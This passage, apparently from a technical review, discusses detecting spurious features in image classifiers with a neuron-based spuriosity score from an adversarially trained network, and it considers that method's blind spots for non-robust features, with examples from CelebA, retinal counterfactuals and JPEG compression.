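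$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here $S(c)$ is the set of neurons that people marked as spurious for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the response of neuron $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of its responses to that class. Sorting by this score puts otters in water at one end and otters on land at the other. The search can also find features that a benchmark's makers didn't intend. In CelebA, where the planted shortcut for hair colour is sex, the search found neurons that responded to faces and seemed to separate people by race.

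The search is limited because it describes the adversarially trained network. If an ordinary network relies on non-robust features, the adversarially trained one has mostly learned to do without them, so its neurons probably don't represent them and nobody will be shown them. The 630 spurious pairs therefore count only shortcuts that people can recognize, and leave out most of what Ilyas and colleagues were studying.

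Wang and colleagues tested 89 models on the sorted pictures. All of them did worse where the spurious features were weak, and they tended to struggle with the same classes. The researchers conclude that a model's biases depend much more on its training data than on how it was trained. That may well hold for features such as water and flowers. But one adversarially trained network supplied all the features, so the comparison could miss wide differences in how the 89 models use non-robust features.

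The same reservation applies to some newer picture pairs. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* (2025) describes a generator that changes a picture of a healthy retina to show disease, or the reverse, while keeping the patient's blood vessels in place. Specialists found the pictures realistic. Robust classifiers guide the changes, so the pairs show the features those classifiers use, and an ordinary classifier may also use others.

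One could use the adversarially trained model in practice, losing some accuracy, so that the description fits the model that makes the decisions. If the original classifier stays in use, the search can miss the shortcut that matters. In the earlier JPEG example, the fine pattern that disappears at quality 75 contributes at most 5 of 255 brightness levels to any pixel, so an adversary allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 levels could erase or imitate it. Adversarial training would probably teach a network to ignore such differences and to tell ants from bees by something else, perhaps the flowers. The search would then turn up flowers, while the original classifier still relied on compression.
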